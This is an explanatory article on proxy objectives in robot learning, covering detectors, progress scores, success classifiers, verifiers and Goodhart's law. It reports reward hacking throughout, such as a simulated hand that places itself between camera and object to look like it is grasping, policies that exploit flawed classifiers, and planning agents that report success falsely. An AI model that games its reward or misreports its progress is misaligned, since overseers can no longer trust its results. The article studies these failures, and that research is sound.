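# Proxy objectives in robot learning: object detectors, progress scores and success classifiers as cheap feedback

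## What is a proxy objective, and why do robots need one?

A proxy objective is a measurable signal that a robot optimises or acts on in place of the *true task goal*, the outcome a person wants. Robots need proxies because they can seldom observe that outcome directly. Someone who asks a robot to open a drawer can see whether it did, but the robot has only camera images, readings of its joint angles, and whatever software its builders wrote to interpret them. A reasonable proxy mostly agrees with the true goal on ordinary attempts. Problems arise on attempts where the two disagree, and learning algorithms can make those attempts more common.

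### One household task

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a chest of drawers and the instruction "open the middle drawer", first in a simulator and then on a physical arm. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. In this task, the policy takes in two camera views and the state of the arm, produces a short burst of motion, then repeats the cycle with new images, for 75 cycles per attempt. One recorded attempt is a *rollout*. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it doesn't, but the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open, the result is a *wrong-object failure*, meaning the robot performed the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

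There are two broad ways to get a robot to do this. One is *planning*, in which software works out the steps before the robot moves (find the middle handle, bring the gripper to it, close, pull, check) and revises them when a check fails. A planner therefore needs information about where things are and which steps the robot has finished.

In *reinforcement learning* nobody writes the steps. The policy makes attempt after attempt, each one earns a number called the *reward*, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Formally, it looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

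$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big],$$

where τ is a rollout, $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula mentions a drawer. The drawer enters only through $r_t$, so the choice of $r_t$ settles what the algorithm is trying to achieve. The obvious choice is to pay 1 if the middle drawer ends 54 mm open and 0 otherwise.

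### Why the robot cannot just measure the goal

That reward is easy to compute in a simulator, which stores the position of every drawer in memory, but a real kitchen has no such record. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that rewards built on direct access to the state of the world suit simulators and specially equipped laboratories. In open-ended real scenes, the information these rewards need is usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

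Engineers can add sensors, and they did so for years. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) give examples in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, including thermal cameras to track liquids, motion-capture systems to follow objects, and accelerometers to determine the state of a door. Each of these works for its own task, so a new task needs a new installation. A sensor inside a drawer can't detect whether a book is on its shelf or a cloth covers a box, and few people would wire up a home for every chore a robot might do there.

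The other option is to have a person judge each attempt, which people do well, but there are too many attempts. One training run in the drawer study consists of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 rollouts, and the researchers needed several runs for each comparison. Assuming ten seconds per video, one person would need 14 hours to label a single run. Luo and colleagues consider it feasible to label one batch of 120 to 512 rollouts by hand, but they write that a learned reward exists to avoid labelling all 5,040 in every run. Assigning a reward to each moment of a rollout by hand would take even longer, since a typical run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states.

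The usual solution is to ask people about a small sample, fit a model to their answers, and let the model score everything else. Any learned model whose output serves as the reward in reinforcement learning is called a *reward model*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. They then trained a neural network to predict rewards that would explain the answers. In eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on the predicted reward, with 700 comparisons per task, performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Singh and colleagues later trained a real robot arm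 using 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions per run, plus a set of example images of success.

It is hard to imagine robot learning at scale without these savings. They also mean that nearly every rollout gets a score that no person has checked.

### Three cheap signals

The automatic signals that recur in robotics differ in what they take in and what they put out.

An *object detector* takes in an image and returns a name, a box and usually a confidence value for each object it finds. Given a photograph of the chest, it might return three drawers and three handles with their positions, which is enough to aim a gripper. To judge whether the robot has done the task, someone has to add a rule, for example that the drawer counts as open once its handle has moved a certain distance in the image. The rule also has to specify which of the three drawer boxes is the "middle" one.

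Progress can be reported as text or as a number. A *progress description* is text that lists which parts of a task are already done ("the gripper holds the handle; the drawer is still closed"), and a planner uses it to choose the next step. A *progress score* is a number that estimates how far the task has advanced. The models that produce these scores may take a single image, a stretch of video, or a pair of images from before and after an action. Nearly all also need a statement of the goal, usually in words. Many recent ones are *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text or scores. A progress score gives the robot feedback long before the drawer is fully open, which matters when complete successes are rare. But progress is hard to judge because it depends on what happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a hidden state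 of the task that no single frame shows. For example, a photograph of a half-open drawer looks the same whether the robot is opening it or pushing it shut.

A *success classifier*, which many papers call a success detector, estimates from images or video whether the task is complete, typically as a probability. In the simplest version, a user supplies pictures of finished tasks, a network learns to distinguish them from other pictures, and the network then scores the robot's camera images. Robometer, one of the reward models in the drawer study, takes the instruction and eight frames spread over the rollout, and outputs the probability of success at the last frame.

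All of these signals make two kinds of mistake, which have different effects and which a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish. A *false positive* is a failed or unfinished attempt that the signal scores as a success, and a *false negative* is a real success that it scores as a failure. If the classifier sometimes misses an open drawer, a planner wastes time on a second pull and a learning policy loses some reward. These false negatives slow the robot down, and they can do more harm if the missed successes are all of one kind. A false positive rewards the policy for failing. Because reinforcement learning steers the policy towards whatever the classifier scores highly, Singh and colleagues trace the exploitation of classifiers to false positives. They use their few human queries on the images the classifier rates as most likely to show success.

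### Goodhart's law, with two early cases

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the attribution to a 1975 text. In robot learning, a score may track the drawer well on a policy's current attempts, but badly after the policy has changed to raise the score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and optimisation can break that correlation.

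*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without achieving the true task goal. The word suggests cunning, but nothing of the sort is required. The algorithm raises a number, and the number was not quite the right one. (The formal theory asks when a proxy is safe from this, and the conditions turn out to be strict.)

Introductions to the subject often cite two cases from 2017, both simulations. They are worth checking against the original sources, because the retellings now differ from them.

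In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never stacks two bricks. So they also rewarded earlier steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the stack. They chose 3 cm because they reasoned that a brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. While they were designing these rewards, one version of the policy flipped the brick over instead of grasping it, which they attributed to a grasping reward that used "the wrong reference point on the brick".

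They did not name the point, but Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identified it as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick turns over. The post's wording led many readers to think that the reward grew with height. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong copy, apparently by one of the post's authors, corrected this by explaining that the policy earned a fixed bonus once the bottom face passed 3 cm. That also explains why the arm did not go on to put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have taken more work for the same bonus.

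Popov and colleagues ran into two more similar failures. One policy learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Another never stacked because it would have stopped collecting the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. All of these failures came from the designers' choice of which quantities to reward. Sensor error played no part, since the rewards were computed from the simulator's exact state.

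The other case is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the policy moved the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Writers often credit this example to the accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues, but the paper doesn't include it. The human evaluators saw a flat image with few clues to depth and preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned their mistake. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth. An automatic success classifier that uses one fixed camera has the same limited depth information.

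### How hard a robot leans on the signal

An error rate that is harmless in one use of a signal can do serious damage in another. As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy is meant to open the middle drawer. In 100 attempts, it opens the middle drawer 20 times, the upper drawer 5 times, and neither in the remaining 75. If the success classifier accepts any attempt that opens a drawer, it is right 95 times out of 100, which seems respectable.

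The mildest way to use the signal is to act on it once. The robot makes an attempt, runs the classifier on the result, and moves on to the next step if the classifier reports success. In 5 cases out of 100, it carries on with the wrong drawer open. That may spoil the rest of the task, but using the classifier this way doesn't make the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

Selecting among attempts optimizes the proxy more strongly. Suppose the robot tries ten times, in simulation or with a reset in between, and keeps one attempt that the classifier accepts. About 94% of such batches contain at least one accepted attempt, and one in five accepted attempts is a wrong drawer. The kept attempt is therefore a success in about 75% of batches and a wrong drawer in about 19%, both nearly four times the rate for a single attempt. A graded score could make this worse. If the classifier consistently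 scored wrong-drawer attempts just above correct ones, keeping the highest-scoring attempt from larger batches would eventually yield almost nothing but wrong drawers. Selection is still limited to what the policy already does.

Training a policy on the signal removes that limit. The reward in this example does not separate the 20 good attempts from the 5 bad ones, so training does not favour either, and each round changes the policy used in the next. Training can also produce behaviour that was absent at the start, as Luo and colleagues note of their own fine-tuning. The policy may then reach situations unlike anything in the classifier's training data, where the classifier is least reliable. A stronger algorithm makes this more likely. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to satisfy a slightly wrong objective, while a weaker one would miss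 it and end up closer to what the designer meant. The 95% in the example applies to the first hundred attempts and may not hold after several thousand more, because the policy may by then be making different kinds of attempts.

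## How does a robot planner use detections, progress descriptions and success checks?

A planner uses object detections, progress descriptions and success checks to decide what the robot does next. Detections list the objects the robot can act on, a progress description shows which parts of the task remain, and a success check determines whether the robot repeats the last step or goes on to the next. These signals don't retrain the robot, so a wrong one affects only the current task.

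### The Inner Monologue loop

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, used a language model as the planner. The model handles only text, so everything the robot perceives has to reach it as words. It chooses from a fixed library of skills, such as "pick up the coke" or "go to the trash", and a separate policy carries out each one. The loop runs as follows:

1. The prompt contains some worked examples, followed by a person's instruction.
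2. The language model writes the name of the next skill, and the robot executes it.
3. Other software examines the result, describes it in a line of text, and appends that line to the prompt.
4. The language model continues the longer prompt with another skill, and the cycle repeats until it writes "done".

Three kinds of feedback can go into step 3. *Object* feedback lists the objects in view. *Success* feedback reports whether the last skill worked. In the kitchen version, the software writes "[success: no]" after a failure and nothing after a success, so a false positive adds nothing to the prompt.

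*Scene* feedback is a progress description. The language model first turns the instruction into sub-goals of the form "[x] is on top of [y]", and after every action the software lists the ones that currently hold. In one example, the robot is moving three blocks into a corner. After it places the last block, the list shows the yellow and brown blocks in the corner but no longer the cyan one, so the planner puts the cyan block back. A check on the last action alone would have reported success and missed the displaced block. However, the list can't include a sub-goal that the language model left out.

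### Where the feedback came from

Huang and colleagues tested the loop in three settings, and the same labels covered quite different sources of information.

| Setting | Object list | Success check | Progress description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tabletop | Simulator's memory | Rule applied to exact positions | Same rule, applied to every sub-goal |
| Real tabletop | MDETR, an object detector | Rule applied to MDETR's boxes | None |
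| Real kitchen | A person | Learned classifier | None |

In the simulation, a placement counted as successful if the object ended higher than its target and within 4 cm of it horizontally. The positions were exact, so this setting tests what a planner can do with accurate feedback but barely tests perception. The researchers added noise to the images and movements to make skills fail. Averaged over eight tasks, with 50 attempts at each, the planner succeeded 38% of the time with the object list alone, 43% when it also had success checks, and 51% when it had the progress description instead of the checks. For putting blocks into bowls of the same colour, the rates were 56%, 70% and 82%, but on two of the eight tasks adding success checks slightly lowered the success rate.

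The real tabletop is the only setting in which every signal came from a detector. The detector, MDETR, searches an image for the possible objects named in a caption. To judge a placement, the software compared the centre of the moved object's bounding box with the intended position, allowing an error of 3 cm for stacking blocks and 10 cm for sorting fruit and bottles onto plates, where objects tend to roll. The 3 cm limit is generous for blocks only 4 cm wide. Huang and colleagues chose it because the centre of the bounding box was often not the centre of the block, so a tighter limit would have rejected good placements. The drawback is that the looser limit accepts more bad ones.

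They ran each method ten times on each of two tasks. An open-loop planner, which ran the detector only at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the object list after each step raised this to 45%, success checks alone raised it to 40%, and using both raised it to 90%. With 20 runs per method, the gap between 45% and 40% is a single run, but the jump to 90% is hard to attribute to chance. The two signals fix different faults. At the start of the stacking task, one block hides another, so a plan based on the first image can leave a block out. Success checks can't fix that, but they prompt the planner to retry failed placements, which were common because the researchers had added noise to the arm's movements.

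In the kitchen, the baseline was SayCan, an earlier planner that weighs a language model's suggestions against learned estimates of which skills can currently work. SayCan isn't told whether a skill succeeded. Over 120 evaluations, it completed 30.8% of tasks. Adding the learned success classifier raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. Much of the gain came from trials in which people deliberately made a skill fail. SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks in these trials, while the planner with both signals completed 44%.

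A person supplied the kitchen object lists, so 48.7% is the figure for feedback the robot could have produced on its own. To test whether software could replace the person, Huang and colleagues compared two object detectors on ten kitchen episodes. ViLD found 72.0% of the objects present, and 85.7% of the objects it reported were there. MDETR found 87.5% of the objects present, but only 39.6% of those it reported were there, so a planner using its list would have been choosing mostly among absent objects. These percentages don't measure how many tasks the planner would have completed with either detector. Even with accurate lists, the language model sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that weren't in the scene.

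### What each kind of error costs

The kitchen's success classifier took the first and last images of an attempt and the name of the skill, and estimated the probability that the skill had worked. To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues then added a second model, which took the same two images without the skill's name and picked the skill from the full library that best matched the change. The system reported success only if the classifier's probability was high enough and the second model picked the skill the robot had attempted. For example, if the robot grasped an apple instead of a coke can, a classifier that mainly detects a full gripper might accept the attempt, while the second model should pick "pick up the apple".

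The extra model makes sense because false positives do more harm to a plan than false negatives. A false negative usually causes only a needless retry, but after a false positive the planner moves on from a step that never happened. For example, the robot drives to the table with an empty gripper, performs "put down the coke", and may report that it has finished. Huang and colleagues point out that the false positive hides part of the true situation from the planner.

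Retrying makes false positives matter more than a classifier's accuracy suggests. Suppose that each attempt at a step really succeeds with probability *p*. The classifier accepts a real success with probability *t* (the true-positive rate) and a failure with probability *f* (the false-positive rate). The planner repeats the step until the classifier accepts an attempt. The probability that the accepted attempt is a real success is then

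$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

A classifier with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10 accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 30% of attempts, 80% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If it succeeds in only 5%, that share drops to 33%, even though the same classifier still classifies about 90% of all attempts correctly. At 5%, the robot fails 19 times for every success, so the classifier accepts an average of 1.9 failures for every 0.95 real successes. A check that works well for a competent skill can therefore be wrong about most of the attempts it accepts when the skill is weak.

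Retrying is still worthwhile in the first case, because it raises a step's success rate from 30% to 80%, with an average of 2.8 attempts. For a task with five such steps, the chance of completing all of them rises from 0.2% to 33%. The planner also reports the other 67% of runs as finished, even though they failed.

For the weak skill, reducing false positives helps far more than catching every success. Raising *t* from 0.95 to 1 increases the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded only from 33% to 34%, while lowering *f* from 0.10 to 0.05 increases it to 50%. A stricter check with *t* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.02 would reach 68%, but the robot would need about 17 attempts on average instead of 7.

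The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that *p*, *t* and *f* stay the same, and that the planner can retry without limit. These assumptions often fail on real robots. A failed grasp can knock a can out of reach, which lowers *p* for every later attempt. A camera angle that causes one classification error may well cause another. If the step is impossible, *p* is zero and the loop can only end in a false positive, after ten attempts on average with this classifier. Huang and colleagues created such a case by making a purple block too heavy to lift. When given the hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one.

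A limit on retries makes some of these errors visible. With the weak skill and at most three attempts, the planner gives up 63% of the time, finishes the step 12% of the time, and wrongly moves on 25% of the time. Without a limit, it wrongly moves on 67% of the time. The limit does not make an accepted attempt more likely to have succeeded, but a planner that gives up can ask for help.

### Vision-language models as checkers

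*ActOR* (2026) still uses hand-written rules to check success. A language model plans for a humanoid robot in an operating room, and each skill returns success when a stated condition holds. For example, a placement succeeds if the object is horizontally inside the destination's box when released. The gaps in such a rule are easy to spot. An instrument that rolls off the tray a second later still counts as placed. However, someone has to write a rule for every skill, and the robot needs reliable object positions to apply it. The planner is instructed to retry a failed skill and, if that doesn't work, to try another approach or skip the object.

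Vision-language models (VLMs) need less preparation because a planner can state the condition in ordinary language. The humanoid system in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025) has a VLM write a question about the video for each step, such as whether the bag is on the table and the robot's hand is empty. *Guardian* (2025), which builds on an existing VLM, checks the plan before the robot moves. It also compares images from before and after each step, and writes out its reasoning before answering yes or no. In *PLanAR* (2026), the robot checks an action's preconditions beforehand and its expected effects afterwards, and a failed check leads to a new plan from the current state.

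According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), spelling out these effects lets other software test whether they occurred, instead of relying on the skill's own report of "success". Some of these tests are more independent than others. In *TrySee* (2026), the same VLM proposes the actions, specifies their intended results, and later checks new images for those results. That can catch a dropped object, but if the VLM misread the instruction, the goal it checks against will contain the same mistake.

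Some systems use a VLM only for recovery. *LERa* (2025) replans from camera images after an error and handled 15 of 18 trials. It relies on the rest of the system to detect the error, so a failure that passes the success check never triggers replanning.

Google DeepMind has built success checks into its general-purpose robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system of two models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM, breaks the task into steps and decides when each one is complete. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that turns images and an instruction into movements, carries out the steps. The team sorted the failures on its long tasks by cause and compared this VLM with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, in the same role.

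| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Success checking caused the fewest failures with either model, and most of the improvement came from better plans. The table doesn't show how much of the 4% came from ending a step too early (a false positive) and how much from ending it too late. The split matters for planning because only ending a step too early leaves work undone.

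The checks also have to be fast enough to keep up with the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested models on recorded rollouts while simulating the delay in their answers, and found that slow models' answers were out of date by the time they arrived. A correct report that the gripper holds a cup is useless if the cup has since slipped. A single camera may also not show whether the robot has succeeded. In one of the paper's examples, no single view showed whether the robot had put a pack of biscuits next to a blue bowl. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a model that is better at combining overhead and wrist camera views, and presents success detection as the way a robot decides whether to retry or move on.

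The model's successor processes continuous video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reports that the new model found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It placed video frames in the correct one of five bands of task progress 57.4% of the time. Google ran these tests itself, and neither figure gives the false-positive rate that the retry calculation requires.

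False positives still happen. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to put two slices of bread in a toaster and press the lever. The planning agent reported success although the bread hadn't gone down. In another trial, it released a plug that it wrongly judged to be fully inserted. In both cases, the physical difference between success and failure was small and easy to miss in an image. The study also re-examined every failed trial and attributed fewer than half of the failures to the agent. In some of the others, the benchmark's success check required meeting a threshold that the instruction never mentioned, so a robot could do exactly what the person asked and still fail.

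### Choosing among several actions

The checks described so far mostly happen after the robot has acted. A *verifier* can also score options in advance, so the robot carries out only the most promising one. *Verify2Act* (2026) does this for whole plans. It takes three candidate plans, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the world, and replans at most twice.

Other systems apply the idea to individual movements. In *DiVeR* (2026), a VLA proposes *N* short movements from the same camera view, a verifier scores each one, and the robot executes the movement with the highest score. This method, called *best-of-N* selection, can improve a robot's performance without further training of the VLA if at least one candidate is good and the verifier can recognise it.

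*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLM-based verifier for this purpose. The researchers took states from recorded human demonstrations, generated pairs of candidate movements, and automatically labelled the one closer to the demonstrated movement as better, which produced 20 million comparisons. On a real arm, the system draws five movements from OpenVLA, a VLA, generates 16 candidates that vary around them, and executes the one the verifier prefers. In four tasks that differed from the training data, it succeeded in 60% of 40 attempts, against 35% for OpenVLA alone. Adding V-GPS, an earlier verifier that ranks actions by a learned estimate of future reward, gave 30%, so it did not help in these tasks. RoboMonkey's improvement was smaller in a simulated benchmark of long tasks, where it raised success from 49.8% to 56.5% after the researchers had fine-tuned both the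 VLA and the verifier. Choosing among 16 candidates takes about 650 milliseconds, which is too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

Other researchers have tried different scores. *VeriSpace* (2026) trains a verifier to judge each movement's geometry and whether it brings the goal closer. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) drops the separate verifier and ranks candidates by a measure of the policy's own confidence. This takes fewer resources, but a policy can be confident and wrong. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off across roughly 150 robot verifiers. The fewer resources a verdict took and the more frequent it was, the less a high score indicated about the task.

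### When more candidates stop helping

With a perfect verifier, extra candidates could only help. Kwok and colleagues estimated the possible gain by always picking the candidate closest to the demonstrated movement, which reduced OpenVLA's error by 59% with 10,000 candidates. Real verifiers did much less well. RoboMonkey's verifier reduced the error by 21% with 64 candidates. V-GPS improved up to 8 candidates and then got worse, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to picking candidates that scored well because of mistakes in its value estimates.

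They conclude that their verifier is robust to reward hacking, but their evidence supports only a narrower claim. The verifier was trained to predict how close a movement is to a demonstrated one, and the test measured that same closeness on states from the same dataset. Closeness is an imperfect measure of success, because a movement can differ from the demonstration and still work, or resemble it and just miss the handle. The real-robot trials always used 16 candidates, so they don't show whether task success would have kept rising with more.

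Khattar, Liu and colleagues (*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, 2026) measured task outcomes directly in 60 simulated test cases. In each, a robot had to complete a task without breaking safety constraints, such as a requirement to avoid a simulated human hand. Their verifier simulated the next five control steps for each candidate and weighted safety and progress equally. They then introduced errors into the verifier's simulation, either by adding noise to the predicted object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. The environment in which the robot acted stayed accurate, so any harm had to come from the choice of candidate.

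On average, more candidates still helped a little with faulty verifiers. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate verifier. The faulty verifiers reduced the safety benefit more. The share of attempts with a violation fell from 10.3% to only 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with the accurate verifier.

In some tasks, considering more candidates clearly made results worse, which these averages don't show. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with a verifier whose simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task that involved handing over a soda, with noise in the object positions, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. When the robot had to place a frying pan, the verifier's score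 for the chosen movements rose by about two thirds over the same range, yet the robot almost never completed the task. With an accurate verifier, its completion rate reached 100%. Khattar and colleagues selected these examples because they show the effect strongly, and the soda and frying-pan results come from only ten attempts per setting, so the 60-case average is a better guide to how much the effect matters overall.

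Discarding every candidate that the verifier predicts to be unsafe still lets some unsafe movements through. In a test on saved decisions from the runs with noisy object positions, the number that got through rose from 95 when the system considered 5 candidates to 161 when it considered all 75. With more candidates to choose from, the system found more dangerous movements that the verifier predicted to be safe, and no filter based on the verifier's predictions could remove them.

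Picking at random among the 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely, worked somewhat better than always taking the top-scoring one. With the best degree of randomness for each type of error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. Random picking made little difference when object positions were noisy. The best degree of randomness also depended on the type of error, which a robot's operators would not usually know in advance.

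## How does an object detector or success classifier become a reward?

An object detector becomes a reward when someone writes a rule that turns its output into a number. For a robot that moves chairs, the number might be the negative distance between the detected chair and its target position. A success classifier already outputs a number, the estimated probability of success, and the usual reward is the logarithm of that probability. Training changes the robot's behavior to increase the reward, so the robot also learns behavior that the detector or classifier mistakenly scores highly.

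### Rules written by hand

Some reward rules compare pictures instead of using a detector. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins over about 580,000 attempts. The reward was 1 if the arm lifted an object and 0 if it didn't, with a small deduction for every extra step. To score an attempt, the robot moved its arm out of the camera's view and took a picture of the bin. It then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin and took another picture. If enough pixels had changed, the attempt counted as a success.

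The pixel change is a proxy for whether the gripper was holding something. Both pictures come after the grasp, so the policy gets no reward for pushing objects around, as it would if the first picture came before the grasp. An empty gripper could still pass if an object rolled or the light changed between the two pictures. The rule also accepts any object, which was fine for this task but would not be for "pick up the red cup".

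The trained policy succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it had not encountered. Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed 28 attempts that the rule had marked as failures and found that 3 had succeeded. The rule can miss small objects because they change few pixels. The review covered only attempts marked as failures, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate.

A reward can also be based on colour. Suppose a robot has to push a red block into a marked square and earns a reward for every red pixel inside the square. The pixel count is a proxy for the block's position, but it also rises when the robot lifts the block towards the camera. A rule that counts the block as delivered when its bounding box lies inside the square has a similar flaw, because a block in mid-air between the camera and the square can also meet this condition.

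Other rules use the position of the gripper, which the robot can calculate accurately from its joint angles. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) rewarded an arm this way for plugging a component into a circuit board. The rule assumes that the gripper holds the component rigidly. If the component slips, the gripper can reach the right place while the pins miss their holes. Singh and colleagues saw a similar failure when they rewarded an arm for bringing its gripper to the position where a cloth should end up covering a box. The policy moved the gripper there in a straight line and left the box uncovered, but the reward did not reflect this because the joint readings contained no information about the cloth.

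### A reward from a text-prompted detector

Newer detectors accept a description in words, so engineers can reuse the same software for many objects. Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024), in *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, used them to train Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, inside a fenced area of about 6 by 5 metres. One task was to move a chair to a goal position. The software calculated the reward as follows:

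1. A detector, Grounding DINO, received the prompt "chair" and returned a bounding box.
2. A segmentation model, Segment Anything, marked the pixels inside the box that belonged to the chair.
3. Depth measurements turned those pixels into points in three-dimensional space.
4. The software estimated the centre of the points and the direction the chair faced, and compared both with the goal.

If *x* is the remaining distance and *w* the remaining difference in direction, the reward is

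$$r = \big(-x + e^{-x} + e^{-10x}\big) + \big(e^{-w} + e^{-10w}\big).$$

The −*x* term keeps the reward changing when the chair is far from the goal, and the $e^{-10x}$ term makes the reward rise steeply near it. With *x* in metres, the position part of the reward is about −0.6 at 1 m from the goal, 1.2 at 10 cm and 2 at the goal.

The formula describes the goal well, but it is computed from whatever the detector finds. If the detector returns a different chair, the robot earns the reward for that chair's position. This was a problem in practice because the detector often found chairs outside the fence. Mendonca and colleagues discarded any detection outside the fence, a step they describe as essential. They also added a standard list of everyday object names to the prompt to reduce false detections, presumably because the detector could then label other objects by their own names.

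Sweeping a paper bag into a target area was harder to score because the bag changed shape and the detector kept classifying it as different things. The researchers therefore accepted eight labels, including "poster" and "street sign", and lowered the required confidence to 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the chair. These settings find the bag more often but also accept more objects that aren't the bag.

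The robot still learned from the noisy reward. After 8 to 15 hours of practice per training run, it succeeded in 100% of tests with the easier chair layout and 80% of sweeping tests. It also stood a long-handled dustpan upright in 60% of tests, using a reward based on the height of the handle. The policy learned to lift the dustpan and drop it so that it landed on its base. This counts as a success because the dustpan ended up standing, though a user might want it put down gently. A height rule also has to account for whether the robot has let go, since the handle is just as high when the gripper is holding it up.

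### Success probabilities as rewards

All these rules require someone to translate success into positions, pixels or heights. That is hard to do for a smoothly draped cloth, and much easier to show in photographs. A classifier learns from a set of images $s_n$ with labels $y_n$, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. Training adjusts the network to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_n \Big[y_n \log p(s_n) + (1-y_n)\log\big(1-p(s_n)\big)\Big],$$

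where $p(s_n)$ is the predicted probability that image $s_n$ shows success. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and becomes very large when it is confident and wrong. During reinforcement learning, the robot's current camera image *s* then earns

$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s).$$

If the reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability of success, it is 0 at a probability of 100%, about −0.7 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%. The logarithm helps the policy learn from small signs of progress when it is still far from succeeding, because an improvement from 0.1% to 1% adds as much reward as one from 10% to 100%.

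Using a classifier's success probability as a reward only works if the probability rises gradually, but a neural network's output often jumps from near 0 to near 1. Singh and colleagues smoothed the jump with mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so that the network also learns intermediate values.

The way the rewards add up over time also matters. A sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so maximising it amounts to asking for success at every step. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, point out that this suits tasks such as balancing, whereas many tasks require success only once. For those, they derived a different rule for the value *Q* of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

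$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p_t + (1-p_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of success now, and $e^{V(s_{t+1})}$ is the probability of success at some later step. The expression in brackets is therefore the probability that the robot succeeds now or, if not, later. In a simulated throwing task, a policy trained with this rule brought the block to within 0.25 of the target at its closest point, compared with 0.36 for a policy trained to be near the target at every step. The two policies' average distances from the target were almost the same.

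Requiring only one success also makes false positives more dangerous. If a classifier wrongly accepts one failed image in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an attempt of 75 steps has about a 7% chance of at least one false success. With the every-step reward, one misclassified image has little effect on the total, but a policy can still collect a high reward by moving to a state the classifier wrongly accepts and staying there.

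### Why policies exploit a fixed classifier

Suppose a developer trains a classifier for opening a drawer, using photographs of finished attempts as positives and images from random arm movements as negatives. Almost all the negatives show a closed drawer with the arm in mid-air, while the positives show an open drawer with the gripper at the handle. A network can separate the two sets by the gripper's position alone and reach the same cross-entropy loss as if it had learned to recognise an open drawer. A policy trained with this classifier as its reward then learns to put its gripper at the handle, collecting nearly the maximum reward while leaving the drawer closed.

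A test on new images from the same two sources would not reveal the problem, because neither source contains a gripper at the handle of a closed drawer. The policy produces such images only once it has begun to improve. In general, the reward pushes the policy towards images that don't resemble the negatives, which come from behaviour before training.

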